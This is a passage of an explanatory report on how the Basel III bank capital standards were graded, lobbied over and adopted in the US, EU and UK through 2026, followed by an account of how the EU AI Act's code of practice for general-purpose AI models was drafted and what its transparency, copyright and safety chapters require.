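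The US grade also depended on a late correction. On 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before publication, the agencies proposed adding missing requirements for banks' own models to their rules. The Committee had extended the deadline so that the assessors could take the proposal into account, and the assessors wrote that they would otherwise have judged this component more severely. Under the 2025 handbook, a country must now finalise such corrections before the deadline.

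Both reviews relied on calculations from the side being assessed (the European Banking Authority for the EU and the US agencies for the United States), which is a weakness in their data. The Authority gave the assessors only summary figures, to protect the banks' anonymity, and the assessors accepted the quality of the data in good faith. But the assessed side had an incentive to make its departures look small, so the large effects found in the EU are probably not exaggerated.

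### What the EU changed and what it kept

The EU corrected several points while the review was under way, but the rating agency Fitch noted that correcting the large ones would require a new law (*EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, The Global Treasurer, 2014). In its formal reply, the EU said it was hard to justify changing the law on derivatives while the Committee was rewriting the CVA charge. It expected guidelines, due by 2018, to limit the special treatment of government bonds. The discount for small businesses was due for review by 2017.

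The EU kept the discount and expanded it. At first it covered borrowers who owed a bank no more than €1.5 million. Regulation (EU) 2019/876 raised the limit to €2.5 million and added a discount of 15% on any amount above it. The EU also kept the derivatives exemptions. It replaced its securitisation rules through Regulation (EU) 2017/2401, but to adopt a new Basel standard rather than to correct its version of the old one.

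*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had argued after the 2014 report that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. The legislators evidently gave more weight to cheap credit for small firms.

### The same borrowers at 32 banks

Even if a country copies the Basel text exactly, its banks' ratios may not be comparable, because the rules let large banks use their own models. Assessors in the consistency reviews do not check how banks apply a rule that matches the Basel text, or how well supervisors enforce it.

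In 2013 the Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. Since the borrowers were identical, any difference in the risk weights had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' demands. The Committee then calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would change from 10% if its risk weights were adjusted to the group's median.

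*Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (July 2013) showed that the ratio could differ from the benchmark by as much as two percentage points in either direction. If two banks each have €10 of capital and hold the same loans, but one calculates risk-weighted assets of about €83 and the other €125, the first reports a ratio of 12% and the second 8%. These were the extremes, and 22 of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark.

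The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. This does not prove that any bank was gaming the rules, because governments and large companies seldom default, which leaves banks with little data for their estimates. The German study of loans from 2008 to 2012 is better evidence of a motive, since it found that banks' risk estimates were lower where a lower estimate saved capital. The Committee's exercise shows how far banks' capital ratios can diverge under the same standard, even without manipulation.

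The output floor limits this divergence, but it is too early to measure by how much. The Basel Committee says members must fully implement the revised risk weights before it can assess their consistency across banks.

### The timetable for the next grades

Between 2012 and 2025 the Committee reviewed members' rules against the older parts of Basel III. It finished reviewing the rules on capital by 2016, on short-term liquidity by 2017, and on stable funding and large exposures by 2025. The 2014 report had covered the United Kingdom as part of the EU. In December 2025 the Committee graded the country separately and found it largely compliant on both stable funding and large exposures (Basel Committee, 2025).

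Reviews of the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights began in 2025. The first leverage ratio reports, published in October 2026, covered Australia, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others. South Korea received the top grade, above the United Kingdom and Canada, according to an article in the Korean edition of HuffPost, *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026).

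The reports on the EU and the United States are due later, in the second quarter of 2027 for the leverage ratio and the second quarter of 2029 for risk weights. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* gave the same dates in December 2025. Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are last, in the second quarter of 2030.

The Committee agreed most of the revised risk weights in December 2017, and they were supposed to take effect in January 2023. If the schedule holds, the Committee will grade the rules of the two largest Western banking markets more than eleven years after the agreement and six years after the deadline. By then their banks will have adapted to the national rules, so correcting those rules will be more expensive.

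### Form, substance and stricter rules

American banks complain that the reviews check the wording of each rule and ignore how much capital the whole system requires. Carney (2025) makes this argument in *ABA Viewpoint*, a series published by the American Bankers Association. The United States applies several requirements above the Basel minimum, including annual stress tests and a higher surcharge for the largest banks. In May 2025 Carney expected the US agencies to set their floor at 100% of the standardised figure, compared with 72.5% under Basel. The country could still receive a poor grade for technical differences. Carney wants stricter requirements in one area to count towards the overall result.

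The argument has some force, because if the purpose is to keep banks solvent, an investor or depositor cares about total capital, not which rule produced it. The EU could make a similar argument, since the 2014 assessors acknowledged that most of its major banks held far more capital than the minimum.

But the 2014 report weakens Carney's main example, because it refers to materially lower figures at some large banks. Carney writes that the assessors faulted the US securitisation formula because it diverged from the Basel text, not because of its results. A rule that is stricter on average can still favour banks that hold the assets it treats lightly, and those banks compete with foreign ones.

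There are other reasons not to let a country's extra requirements offset its weak rules. The country can withdraw the extra requirements at any time, and the weak rules would remain. Carney goes on to call for the US to withdraw its additional rules, describing them as redundant and saying that reform of the RCAP would matter much less without them. Offsetting would also turn each review into a negotiation over how much stress testing makes up for a lenient rule on derivatives, whereas comparing one rule at a time, though crude, applies the same test to every country.

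The handbook of November 2025 partly addresses the critics' objections. It requires assessors to put substance over form, and the reviewers of each draft must give an opinion on whether the assessors have done so, but it keeps the ban on offsetting.

### What grading has achieved

Grading has not reliably made countries adopt the standards faster. The EU and the United States both brought their first Basel III capital rules into force on 1 January 2014, a year after the agreed start, while memories of the crisis were fresh. Members have adopted the final package more slowly under the same public monitoring, and a quarter of them had not published all their rules by September 2026, more than three and a half years after the deadline. Publicity may have prevented longer delays, but political will seems to matter more.

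Countries' record of adopting the Basel standards faithfully is mixed, and it depends on whether supervisors or legislators made the departure. Supervisors were willing to correct their own rules before the grade became final, as the American agencies did in November 2014. They care about their standing with the colleagues who do the grading, and they can often act without a vote in parliament. The grade had little visible effect on departures that legislators had chosen deliberately, such as the derivatives exemptions that the European Parliament had wanted and the ban on credit ratings that Congress had imposed. This pattern rests on only two reviews, and the US market-risk rule is an exception, because the agencies could have changed it themselves but chose to wait.

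Marking late countries "non-compliant" by default may even work against faithful adoption. A country removes the mark by publishing any final rules, and the check on their content can come years later. In the short term, a government under pressure therefore gains more from publishing rules quickly than from making sure they match the Basel standards.

Some gaps also closed because the Committee changed its standards. By the time it graded the US securitisation formula, it was already preparing a similar method. In the December 2017 package, it let countries split home loans into a safer and a riskier part, the practice for which it had marked down the EU three years earlier.

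## 2017 to 2026: banks' lobbying over the final Basel III rules

The December 2017 package was costly for large banks because the output floor limited how much capital they could save by using their own models, and new market-risk rules raised the capital they needed for trading. The Committee had finished negotiating, so banks took their objections to the legislators and agencies that had to write the package into law. As of early December 2026, the American agencies had still not adopted it.

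### How the output floor works

Suppose a bank's own models give €60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives €100 billion. Without a floor, the bank's minimum capital at 8% is €4.8 billion. The floor requires it to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion, which raises the minimum to €5.8 billion. If its models gave €80 billion, it would need no extra capital. The comparison covers the whole bank, so a high figure for company loans can offset a low one for mortgages.

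Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. If the bank in the example cut its modelled figure to €50 billion, it would still need €5.8 billion in capital. But the floor applies equally to banks that understate their risks and banks whose loans are safe, so banks in the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, with large portfolios of mortgages that seldom default, had reason to complain.

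The Committee planned to phase the floor in over five years, from 50% of the standard figure to 72.5%. A one-year postponement during the pandemic moved the start to January 2023 and the end to January 2028.

### The American proposal of July 2023

The US agencies published their proposed version on 27 July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank had failed. It would have applied to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, starting in July 2025 and with full effect from July 2028. It would have made banks' risk calculations more uniform and required more banks to count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Investment losses had helped bring down the three failed banks.

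The agencies estimated that requirements for core capital (common equity) would rise by 16% in aggregate, and they said in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) that most banks already had enough capital to comply. The increase for the eight largest banks would be 19%. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, put it at about 25%, based on his bank's calculations.

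Banks had expected the final rules to move capital requirements around but leave the total mostly flat, according to the Gulf Times' *What is Basel and why has it been so contentious?* They had reason to, because the Committee's governing body had said in 2016 that it did not want the last reforms to raise overall requirements significantly. The law firm Jones Day complained in *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Increased Capital Requirements for Large Banks* (2023) that the US proposal "gold-plates Basel standards", meaning it added national requirements on top of the international ones. Dimon asked what the point of Basel had been if American banks were to face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

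The Basel standards are minimums, so the agencies were free to exceed them. Dimon's complaint was about competition, the same concern that had led American banks to want an international rule in the 1980s. This time the banks cited the international rule to argue against a stricter domestic one.

The Federal Reserve Board voted four to two to issue the proposal, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) voted three to two, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). By 2026 Michelle Bowman, who dissented at the Board, was in charge of its bank supervision, and Travis Hill, who dissented at the FDIC, was its chairman.

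### Adverts, comment letters and the softer plan of 2024

In September 2023 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks with more than $100 billion in assets, launched a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame" with print, radio and online advertising. The institute's president, Greg Baer, called it the largest media campaign in the organisation's history. Goldman Sachs ran its own print adverts urging Washington to "stop the squeeze".

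The most unusual advert ran during a Sunday night football game watched by nearly 20 million people. It showed unhappy-looking people at work and at the shops, and blamed the Federal Reserve for "unnecessary capital rules" that would raise the cost of everything. American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football* traced it to Center Forward, a non-profit group chaired by a former Democratic congressman. The group raised $18.8 million in 2021. It does not have to disclose its donors, and its director declined to name them, so it is unclear whether banks paid for the advert.

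The same September, six associations, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the agencies alleging breaches of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. They said the agencies had relied on unpublished data and analyses. The associations wanted the agencies to release the material, propose the rule again and allow another 120 days for comment.

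The letter laid the groundwork for a lawsuit without openly threatening one. Isaac Boltansky, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, told National Mortgage News that the industry seemed more willing to fight than at any time in recent memory and that litigation was possible. He doubted that the letter would force a new proposal but thought it would add to the pressure for a softer rule.

American Banker's *Walls are closing in on the Basel capital reforms* reported that groups across the ideological spectrum had objected by the extended deadline in January 2024, which the banks were eager to publicize. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association filed more than 300 pages of their own objections.

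Michael Barr, then the Board's vice chair for supervision, made partial concessions. (As an academic, he had co-written the 2006 article with Miller on how open the Basel process had become.) In a September 2024 speech, he outlined a revised plan that cut the increase for the biggest banks from 19% to 9%, according to Banking Dive. The agencies never formally proposed the revised plan. After the presidential election that November, Barr gave up the supervision post but stayed on the Board as a governor, and Bowman took over the post in 2025.

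### The March 2026 proposals

On 19 March 2026 the agencies replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals. The one that implements Basel III would slightly raise core capital requirements for the largest banks. News reports focused on a 4.8% cut in those requirements, which comes from two American rules: the surcharge on banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and the annual stress tests, in which the Board estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession.

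The estimates come from the Board's own staff, in Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*:

| Source of the change in core capital requirements | Largest, most international banks | Other banks above $100 billion | Banks below $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III proposal | +1.4% | – | – |
| Surcharge on systemically important banks | −3.8% | – | – |
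| Revised standardised approach | – | −6.1% | −7.8% |
| Counting unrealised gains and losses on securities | – | +3.1% | – |
| Stress-test changes | −2.4% | −2.2% | – |
| **Total** | **−4.8%** | **−5.2%** | **−7.8%** |

The 1.4% increase combines higher requirements for trading with lower ones for ordinary lending. The other reductions do not in themselves conflict with Basel, because the stress tests are an American addition and the surcharge formula the Board wants to loosen is stricter than the alternative in its rules.

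For lending, the proposal goes further than the output floor. It would abolish the approach that let the largest banks use their own models for credit risk, leaving no modelled figure to limit. For trading, banks would keep their models, but the agencies dropped the floor and would use the standard method as a ceiling instead.

In the earlier example, a bank's models give $60 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives $100 billion. If that bank only traded, Basel's floor would raise its total to $72.5 billion, while the American proposal would leave it at $60 billion. If the models gave $120 billion instead, the bank would have to use that figure under Basel but only $100 billion under the proposal, which would let it use the lower result in either case.

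Barr was the only one of the Board's seven members to vote against all three proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026), he counted more than 20 material departures that were more lenient than Basel III and feared a "race to the bottom" as other countries copied them. One would reduce the penalty for modelling risks that have too few market prices. Another would give all securitisations a favourable setting in the formula that Basel reserves for those that are simple and transparent enough. Barr conceded that one could perhaps rationalise each departure on its own, but he objected to their combined effect.

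The staff defended the market-risk rules as better suited to American firms, because the rules recognise diversification more fully and let banks use models where the data are good. They also argued that Basel III and the stress tests overlap. Both require capital for trading losses and for operational risk, such as fraud or failed systems. The staff expected the total capital required for these risks to change little if Basel III raised the charge and the stress tests reduced it. Barr calculated that the market-risk and stress-test changes together would reduce the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. The double-counting argument is reasonable in principle, but the two sides evidently disagree about whether the agencies removed only the overlap.

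The Board and Barr disagreed more clearly about the surcharge. When the Board introduced it, it intended a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which can vanish in a panic, to make up 20% of the score that determines the surcharge, but the share turned out to be about 30%. The Board now proposes to lower it to 20%, "as originally intended". Barr replied that the share was higher because banks relied on this funding more than the Board had realised, so the danger was greater too. The surcharge changes alone would cut core requirements by $33 billion. Barr put the total reduction for the largest banks, including the effect of an earlier relaxation of the leverage rules, at 6%, or $60 billion, on a slightly wider measure of capital.

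Smaller banks would gain more in percentage terms. The risk weight for a company loan would fall from 100% to 95%, and the weight for assets without a specific category from 100% to 90%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Barr complained that, for these banks, the agencies had copied the parts of the large-bank proposal that lower risk weights and mostly left out the parts that raise them.

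### The banks' demands in June 2026

Banks liked the new version much better, but they did not stop asking. Comments closed on 18 June 2026, and the Miami Herald's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, a Reuters report, described three main requests:

- **Trading:** lower capital for market risk, on the ground that the stress tests already cover it. Some of the industry's suggestions could shrink the proposed increase dramatically or erase it.
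- **Credit cards:** no capital for unused credit lines. Banks need none today because they can cancel the lines at any moment. The agencies want to count 10% of the unused amount, so a customer with $10,000 of unspent credit would add $1,000 to the bank's exposures. They doubt that banks would really cut off their customers in a crisis.
- **The surcharge:** a larger adjustment for economic growth. The Board proposed to correct for growth since about 2019, and the banks wanted to go back to 2015, when the surcharge was created.

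The associations calculated that the whole package would reduce capital at the eight largest banks by about $22 billion, or 2.7%. This reduction is far smaller than the official figure, though the two do not cover exactly the same banks. The banks were asking for further relief, so they had an interest in showing that they had received little so far. The same caution applies to three trade bodies' estimate that capital for trading would rise by 30% to 89%, reported in Traders Union's *Wall Street groups seek further easing of U.S. Basel capital rules*. If that estimate covers only the Basel part of the package, it leaves out the relief from the stress tests.

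According to SIFMA (2026), the IIF, which had pressed for internal models in Basel II almost thirty years earlier, was among the associations that commented jointly on the market-risk rules that day. The tone had changed since 2023. Bowman had let banks know that they should keep their comments measured, and one association that had found nearly 100 problems planned to raise only a few dozen. Several groups urged the agencies to finish quickly. Delay had greatly benefited banks in 2023, but it now hurt those that expected a lighter rule.

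The Board adopted the stress-test changes first, by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will average the results over two years and ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Board was preparing to finalise the Basel III rules and the surcharge. On 6 December, Gayed (2026) wrote in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the vote was scheduled for 10 December. Until then the United States had no final rule, almost nine years after the agreement in Basel.

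### The EU's exceptions to the output floor

The EU moved earlier and wrote its concessions into the law. Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 has applied most of the final package since 1 January 2025, two years after the Basel date. The output floor started at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. The bank in the example has a modelled figure of €60 billion against a standard €100 billion, so the floor does not affect it yet.

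Exceptions for particular kinds of loan will last longer. Most European companies have no external credit rating, because they borrow from banks rather than issue bonds. The standard method usually gives an unrated company a weight of 100%, however sound it is. The European Banking Federation, the main lobby of the EU's banks, argued that the floor would therefore penalise lending to good mid-sized firms. Under the 2024 law, banks may use a weight of 65% for an unrated company when they calculate the floor until the end of 2032, if they estimate its probability of default at no more than 0.5%.

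The 65% weight can cancel the floor's effect completely. Suppose the example bank's €100 billion of standard risk-weighted assets consists entirely of loans to unrated companies that qualify. The standard figure then drops to €65 billion, and 72.5% of that is about €47 billion. The modelled €60 billion is higher, so the bank keeps using it and doesn't need the extra €1 billion of capital.

The condition is also awkward because the bank itself estimates the default probability. The floor was meant to limit the damage when banks' estimates are too low, and the German evidence showed that banks understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest. Supervisors must approve the models, which gives some protection, but they had also approved the German banks' models.

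Under a separate exception for home loans, member states may let banks give the safest part of a mortgage, up to 55% of the property's value, a risk weight of 10% instead of 20% in the floor calculation. Past losses must have been very low. This exception also ends in 2032, and it matters most to countries whose banks hold many safe mortgages.

The Commission had put both exceptions in its 2021 proposal. It refused another industry request, to apply the floor only to the capital requirements that come from Basel and not to the EU's own additions. In its 2022 opinion, the ECB objected to the exceptions because they could leave banks short of capital for the risks concerned. The EU calls the exceptions transitional, but the discount for small-business loans was also due for review, and the legislators expanded it.

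### Market risk: waiting for Washington

The EU legislators allowed the Commission to postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years if other large financial centres did not apply comparable ones. In July 2024 the Commission moved the start from January 2025 to January 2026, and in June 2025 it moved the start again, to January 2027.

The Commission justified both postponements on grounds of competitiveness. Trading is the business in which the largest European banks compete most directly with American ones, and clients can move a derivatives trade to New York more easily than a mortgage. If the EU raised capital requirements for trading before the United States had decided what to do, European banks would bear a cost that their American rivals did not. The second postponement used up the two years of delay the Commission was allowed. In late 2025 it consulted on softening the rules for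 the first three years after they took effect.

Outside the EU, the United Kingdom also delayed the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, first planned to start in January 2025, then moved the date to July 2025 and later to January 2026. In January 2025 it postponed the whole package to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American rules and the effect on competitiveness and growth. That July it proposed delaying the rules on banks' own market-risk models by another year, to January 2028. It kept 2030 as the end date for phasing in the output floor, so banks will have less time to adjust.

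Canada had introduced the output floor early. In February 2025 its supervisor stopped raising the floor, leaving it at 67.5%, and said it would wait to see what other countries did.

American banks' campaign helped to delay the rule at home, and the delay gave banks elsewhere an argument for postponement that their governments found hard to resist. The American banks did not need to lobby in Brussels, London or Ottawa to get this result. Common standards can remove each country's fear of being stricter than its neighbours only if countries adopt them at roughly the same time, and the United States, the largest market, had not done so. If it adopts a lighter market-risk rule, foreign banks can extend the argument from timing to content and ask for the same terms.

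### How far adoption had got by September 2026

Three quarters of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had published all the final Basel III rules by 30 September 2026, and 47% had them fully in effect. The Committee excludes Russia from these figures. Only three members had published further parts of the package in the previous twelve months.

Countries have been slowest to adopt the rules for business that crosses borders most easily, which fits the competitiveness argument. The revised rules for credit risk and operational risk, and the output floor, were in effect in around 85% of jurisdictions. The charge for deterioration in the credit of derivatives counterparties was in effect in nearly 70%, and the market-risk rules in just over 40%. With few exceptions, members had announced that banks must apply all the standards by April 2027.

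These figures count published and applicable rules, so the 85% includes both a jurisdiction with a 55% floor and long exceptions and one that applies the full 72.5% floor without exceptions.

### Whether higher requirements make loans dearer

Banks' main public argument was that the rules would reduce lending. The Bank Policy Institute warned that the 2023 plan would reduce banks' capacity to lend to home buyers, motorists, card holders and small firms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Banks Are Worried About the Basel III Endgame*. Stephen Miran, a governor who supported the March 2026 proposals, similarly wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran* (2026) that the burden of capital rules falls on banks first but can reach the rest of the economy through reduced lending.

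A €100 loan with a 100% risk weight needs €8 of capital at the minimum ratio. A 16% increase in required capital brings that to €9.28, so the bank replaces €1.28 of debt with capital. If shareholders expect a return of 12% and debt costs 4%, the change costs the bank about 10 cents a year. If the bank passes on the full cost, the borrower's interest rate rises by about a tenth of a percentage point.

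That example is invented, but research for the Basel Committee in 2010 found an effect of a similar order of magnitude. It estimated that each extra percentage point on the capital ratio would raise lending rates by 0.13 percentage points if shareholders kept demanding the same return. Many economists consider that assumption too pessimistic, because shares in a safer bank are less risky and investors should accept a lower return on them. Lending rates would still rise somewhat, because taxes and expected government rescues favour debt.

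An effect that is small on average can still be large for particular loans. The amount of lending responds to capital rules, as the growth in loans at the German banks with lower requirements showed. Dimon predicted that some activities, including mortgages, would move entirely from banks to lenders outside the capital rules. The Board's staff now say that excessive requirements for mortgages may have contributed to such a shift. If so, a stricter rule for banks can move risk to places where supervisors see less of it.

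Supporters of higher requirements answer that the lending argument leaves out what happens when a bank has too little capital. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, compared capital with the down payment on a house. The bank asks the buyer to bear the first 20% of losses, and the public can reasonably ask something similar of the bank. In *Statement of Oscar Valdés Viera*, for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Valdés Viera (2026) argued that strong capital makes bailouts less likely and limits the fragility that can turn into a wider crisis. A bank that has just lost much of its capital also cuts lending, and does so in a recession, when borrowers have few alternatives.

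The agencies' observation that most banks already had enough capital in 2023 weakens the prediction of an abrupt fall in credit. The prediction could still prove right, because banks like to keep a margin above the minimum and would probably want to rebuild it. The evidence suggests that borrowers would face a modest cost, well below what the football advert implied. The benefit is harder to measure because it depends on how often crises happen and how much harm capital would have prevented. The eight largest American banks hold around 60% of the sector's assets, Barr noted in a June 2026 speech published by the BIS, so a mistake about their requirements would be expensive.

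### Do banks capture the process?

Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers the rules that govern it towards its own interests. Lall's account of Basel II is the best-known argument that this happened in Basel, and it is based on the large banks' early access to the negotiators.

Kevin Young examined the same negotiations in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), using documents and interviews, and reached a more cautious conclusion. He agreed that the banks' associations had extraordinary access to the Committee, but found that they often failed to get what they asked for and that in some cases their lobbying made regulators more determined. Young and Lall disagree more about what would count as proof than about the facts. Lall stresses that the most important decision, to let banks use their own ratings, favoured the banks, while Young examines a wider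 range of demands, including those the Committee turned down.

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann and three co-authors, compares national regulators' positions on proposals in the Basel Committee with those of banks in their countries. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if the country's leading bank opposed it. The effect came mainly from regulators who had previously worked at large banks. Smaller banks had no measurable influence, even where their combined share of the domestic market was larger.

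This is harder to explain as sensible concern for the national economy, because that concern should also cover small banks. A regulator and a large bank might still agree because they know the same facts about the domestic market. The result for former bankers suggests sympathy or shared ways of thinking, but does not show which. The study also found that the bargaining considerably weakened the proposals.

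Research on regulatory capture has focused on the negotiations in Basel, but the largest changes to the final package came afterwards. In the United States, the change that looks most like successful lobbying came in 2024, when the official who had proposed a 19% increase in capital requirements reduced it to 9% after months of pressure, though banks were not the only critics. The change from an increase to a cut in 2026 has a more ordinary political explanation. Bowman and Hill had voted against the stricter plan before the advertising began, and after the election they had the authority to replace it.

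## 2023 to July 2025: how the AI code was written

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each drafted some, but neither proposed a code of practice. The Council wanted to extend the rules for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission adopted an implementing act. The Parliament wanted the Act itself to set duties for "foundation models", then a common term for large models on which other companies build applications.

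The idea for the code seems to have come from Italy, France and Germany. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, an informal paper from November 2023, they argued that the risks of AI lie in its uses rather than in the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have had to provide a model card, a document describing the model's size, intended use and limits, along with the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could have checked the cards, and companies could have reported developers that broke the code. The governments would have considered sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The governments also opposed a "two-tier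 approach", with stricter rules for the most powerful models.

European developers such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France had pressed for lighter rules. American companies wanted them too, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that the Act would be a "historic failure" if it left out foundation models.

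### How codes of practice entered the AI Act

The Council, the Parliament and the Commission settled the matter in private negotiations that ended in December 2023 with a 36-hour session. They published no record of who proposed codes of practice. According to Alexander Peukert, a law professor who later co-chaired the work on the code's copyright rules, the idea apparently came from the three governments' paper.

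The governments got a code, but not most of what they had argued for. The code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, whose duties are binding and backed by fines. The Act also sets a second tier of duties for models with systemic risk. It gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could write common rules itself if the drafters produced no adequate code.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the same outcome a defeat for regulation, because the negotiators left important safeguards to a voluntary text. That is fair if one starts from the Parliament's position, but the result was much stricter than Italy, France and Germany had asked for.

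### Three drafts and a late final text

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office, which the Commission had set up only in January 2024, called for participants at the end of July and opened a public consultation. It received 427 submissions before the consultation closed on 18 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September.

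Providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups needed a presence there and a legitimate interest, while academics needed only relevant expertise.

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text without pay. They worked in four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical protections, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical protections. Most of the 13 came from computer science or AI governance, and only those in charge of copyright were lawyers. A majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge.

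Drafts of the code appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before providers' duties began to apply.

The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate the groups, but never did. The parts ended up so different in style that the Commission published them as three separate documents. The copyright chapter is in dense legal prose, while the safety chapter has diagrams and a long glossary.

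### Who could decide what

The chairs decided on the wording, and nobody held a formal vote on it, but the chairs could not give the code legal effect. Providers decided whether to sign. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether the code adequately covered the duties in the Act.

The chairs also did not need a consensus. Peukert writes that they were free to adopt rules that most participants rejected, and that they did so. European standards bodies, by contrast, have to seek consensus when they write a harmonised standard, and under EU data protection law the industry prepares codes of conduct. Peukert knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument that the EU asked independent experts to draft in a similar way. The Act mentions independent experts only among those who "may support the process".

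The chairs had less freedom in practice than this suggests, because a code that no large provider signed would have been nearly useless. Signing and approval took only three weeks, and Peukert infers from this that the July text already contained nothing that any of the main parties would have refused to accept.

The AI Office also had considerable influence. It wrote the consultation questions, selected the chairs and gave them legal advice. It kept the template for the public summary of training content for itself, although the Act lists this among the matters for a code, so every provider must use the template whether or not it signs the code. The member states contributed little, because the Board and its steering group on general-purpose models started work only at the end of 2024. The Parliament had no formal role under the Act, but the chairs consulted it on every draft.

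The chairs of the AI code were outsiders with no power to enforce it, and they had to produce a text that the companies it covered would accept. Providers could therefore bargain during the drafting by threatening not to sign. Banks cannot make this threat over the Basel standards, because bank supervisors write those standards themselves and do not need the banks' signatures.

### What changed between the drafts

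| Version | Commitments | Performance indicators | Systemic risks named for assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None yet, only measures and sub-measures | Planned | Six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 21 | Included as examples | Five, among them large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 18 | Dropped | Discrimination moved to an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | 12 | None | Four, without discrimination |

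The chairs cut less than the fall in the number of commitments suggests. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had separate commitments on identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and collecting evidence. The final text covers the same subjects in three commitments. It also moves external assessment from its own commitment into the rules on risk analysis.

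The performance indicators were a more substantial loss, at least in principle, because they would have given the AI Office something to count. One measured the share of a provider's identified risks for which it had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The chairs dropped the indicators in the third draft and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. That defence is reasonable for indicators like this one, since a company could meet the target by setting its unacceptable level too high. But the chairs had called the indicators preliminary, and they might have developed better ones.

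### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Signatories of the Transparency chapter document each model on a standard form, which they keep up to date. They give relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and to the AI Office on request. Much of this resembles the model card that the three governments proposed in 2023.

The Copyright chapter requires signatories to have a written copyright policy. When they collect training data from the web, they must take only content they can lawfully access and respect rightsholders' machine-readable opt-outs. They must also reduce the risk that their models produce infringing material, and name a contact for complaints. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a September 2025 brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger criticise the chapter because its rules on data collection cover only web crawling. Companies also get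 data in other ways, such as from their own users.

### The Safety and Security chapter

The ten commitments in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

Each signatory starts by writing a framework, a general plan for managing systemic risks. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it and review it at least once a year. The framework defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. It also describes the protections needed at each tier and includes the company's estimate of when its models will reach a higher one.

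Four risks are compulsory subjects of assessment:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests.

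A company might, for example, define three tiers of cyberattack capability. Models in the first can help a beginner with simple attacks, those in the second can break into an ordinary company's network, and those in the third can disable a well-defended power grid. Tests place a new model in the second tier, but the testers suspect they have not found everything it can do. The safety margin might then require the company to add the protections planned for the third tier. If the company still cannot justify the risk, it must hold the model back or restrict access to it.

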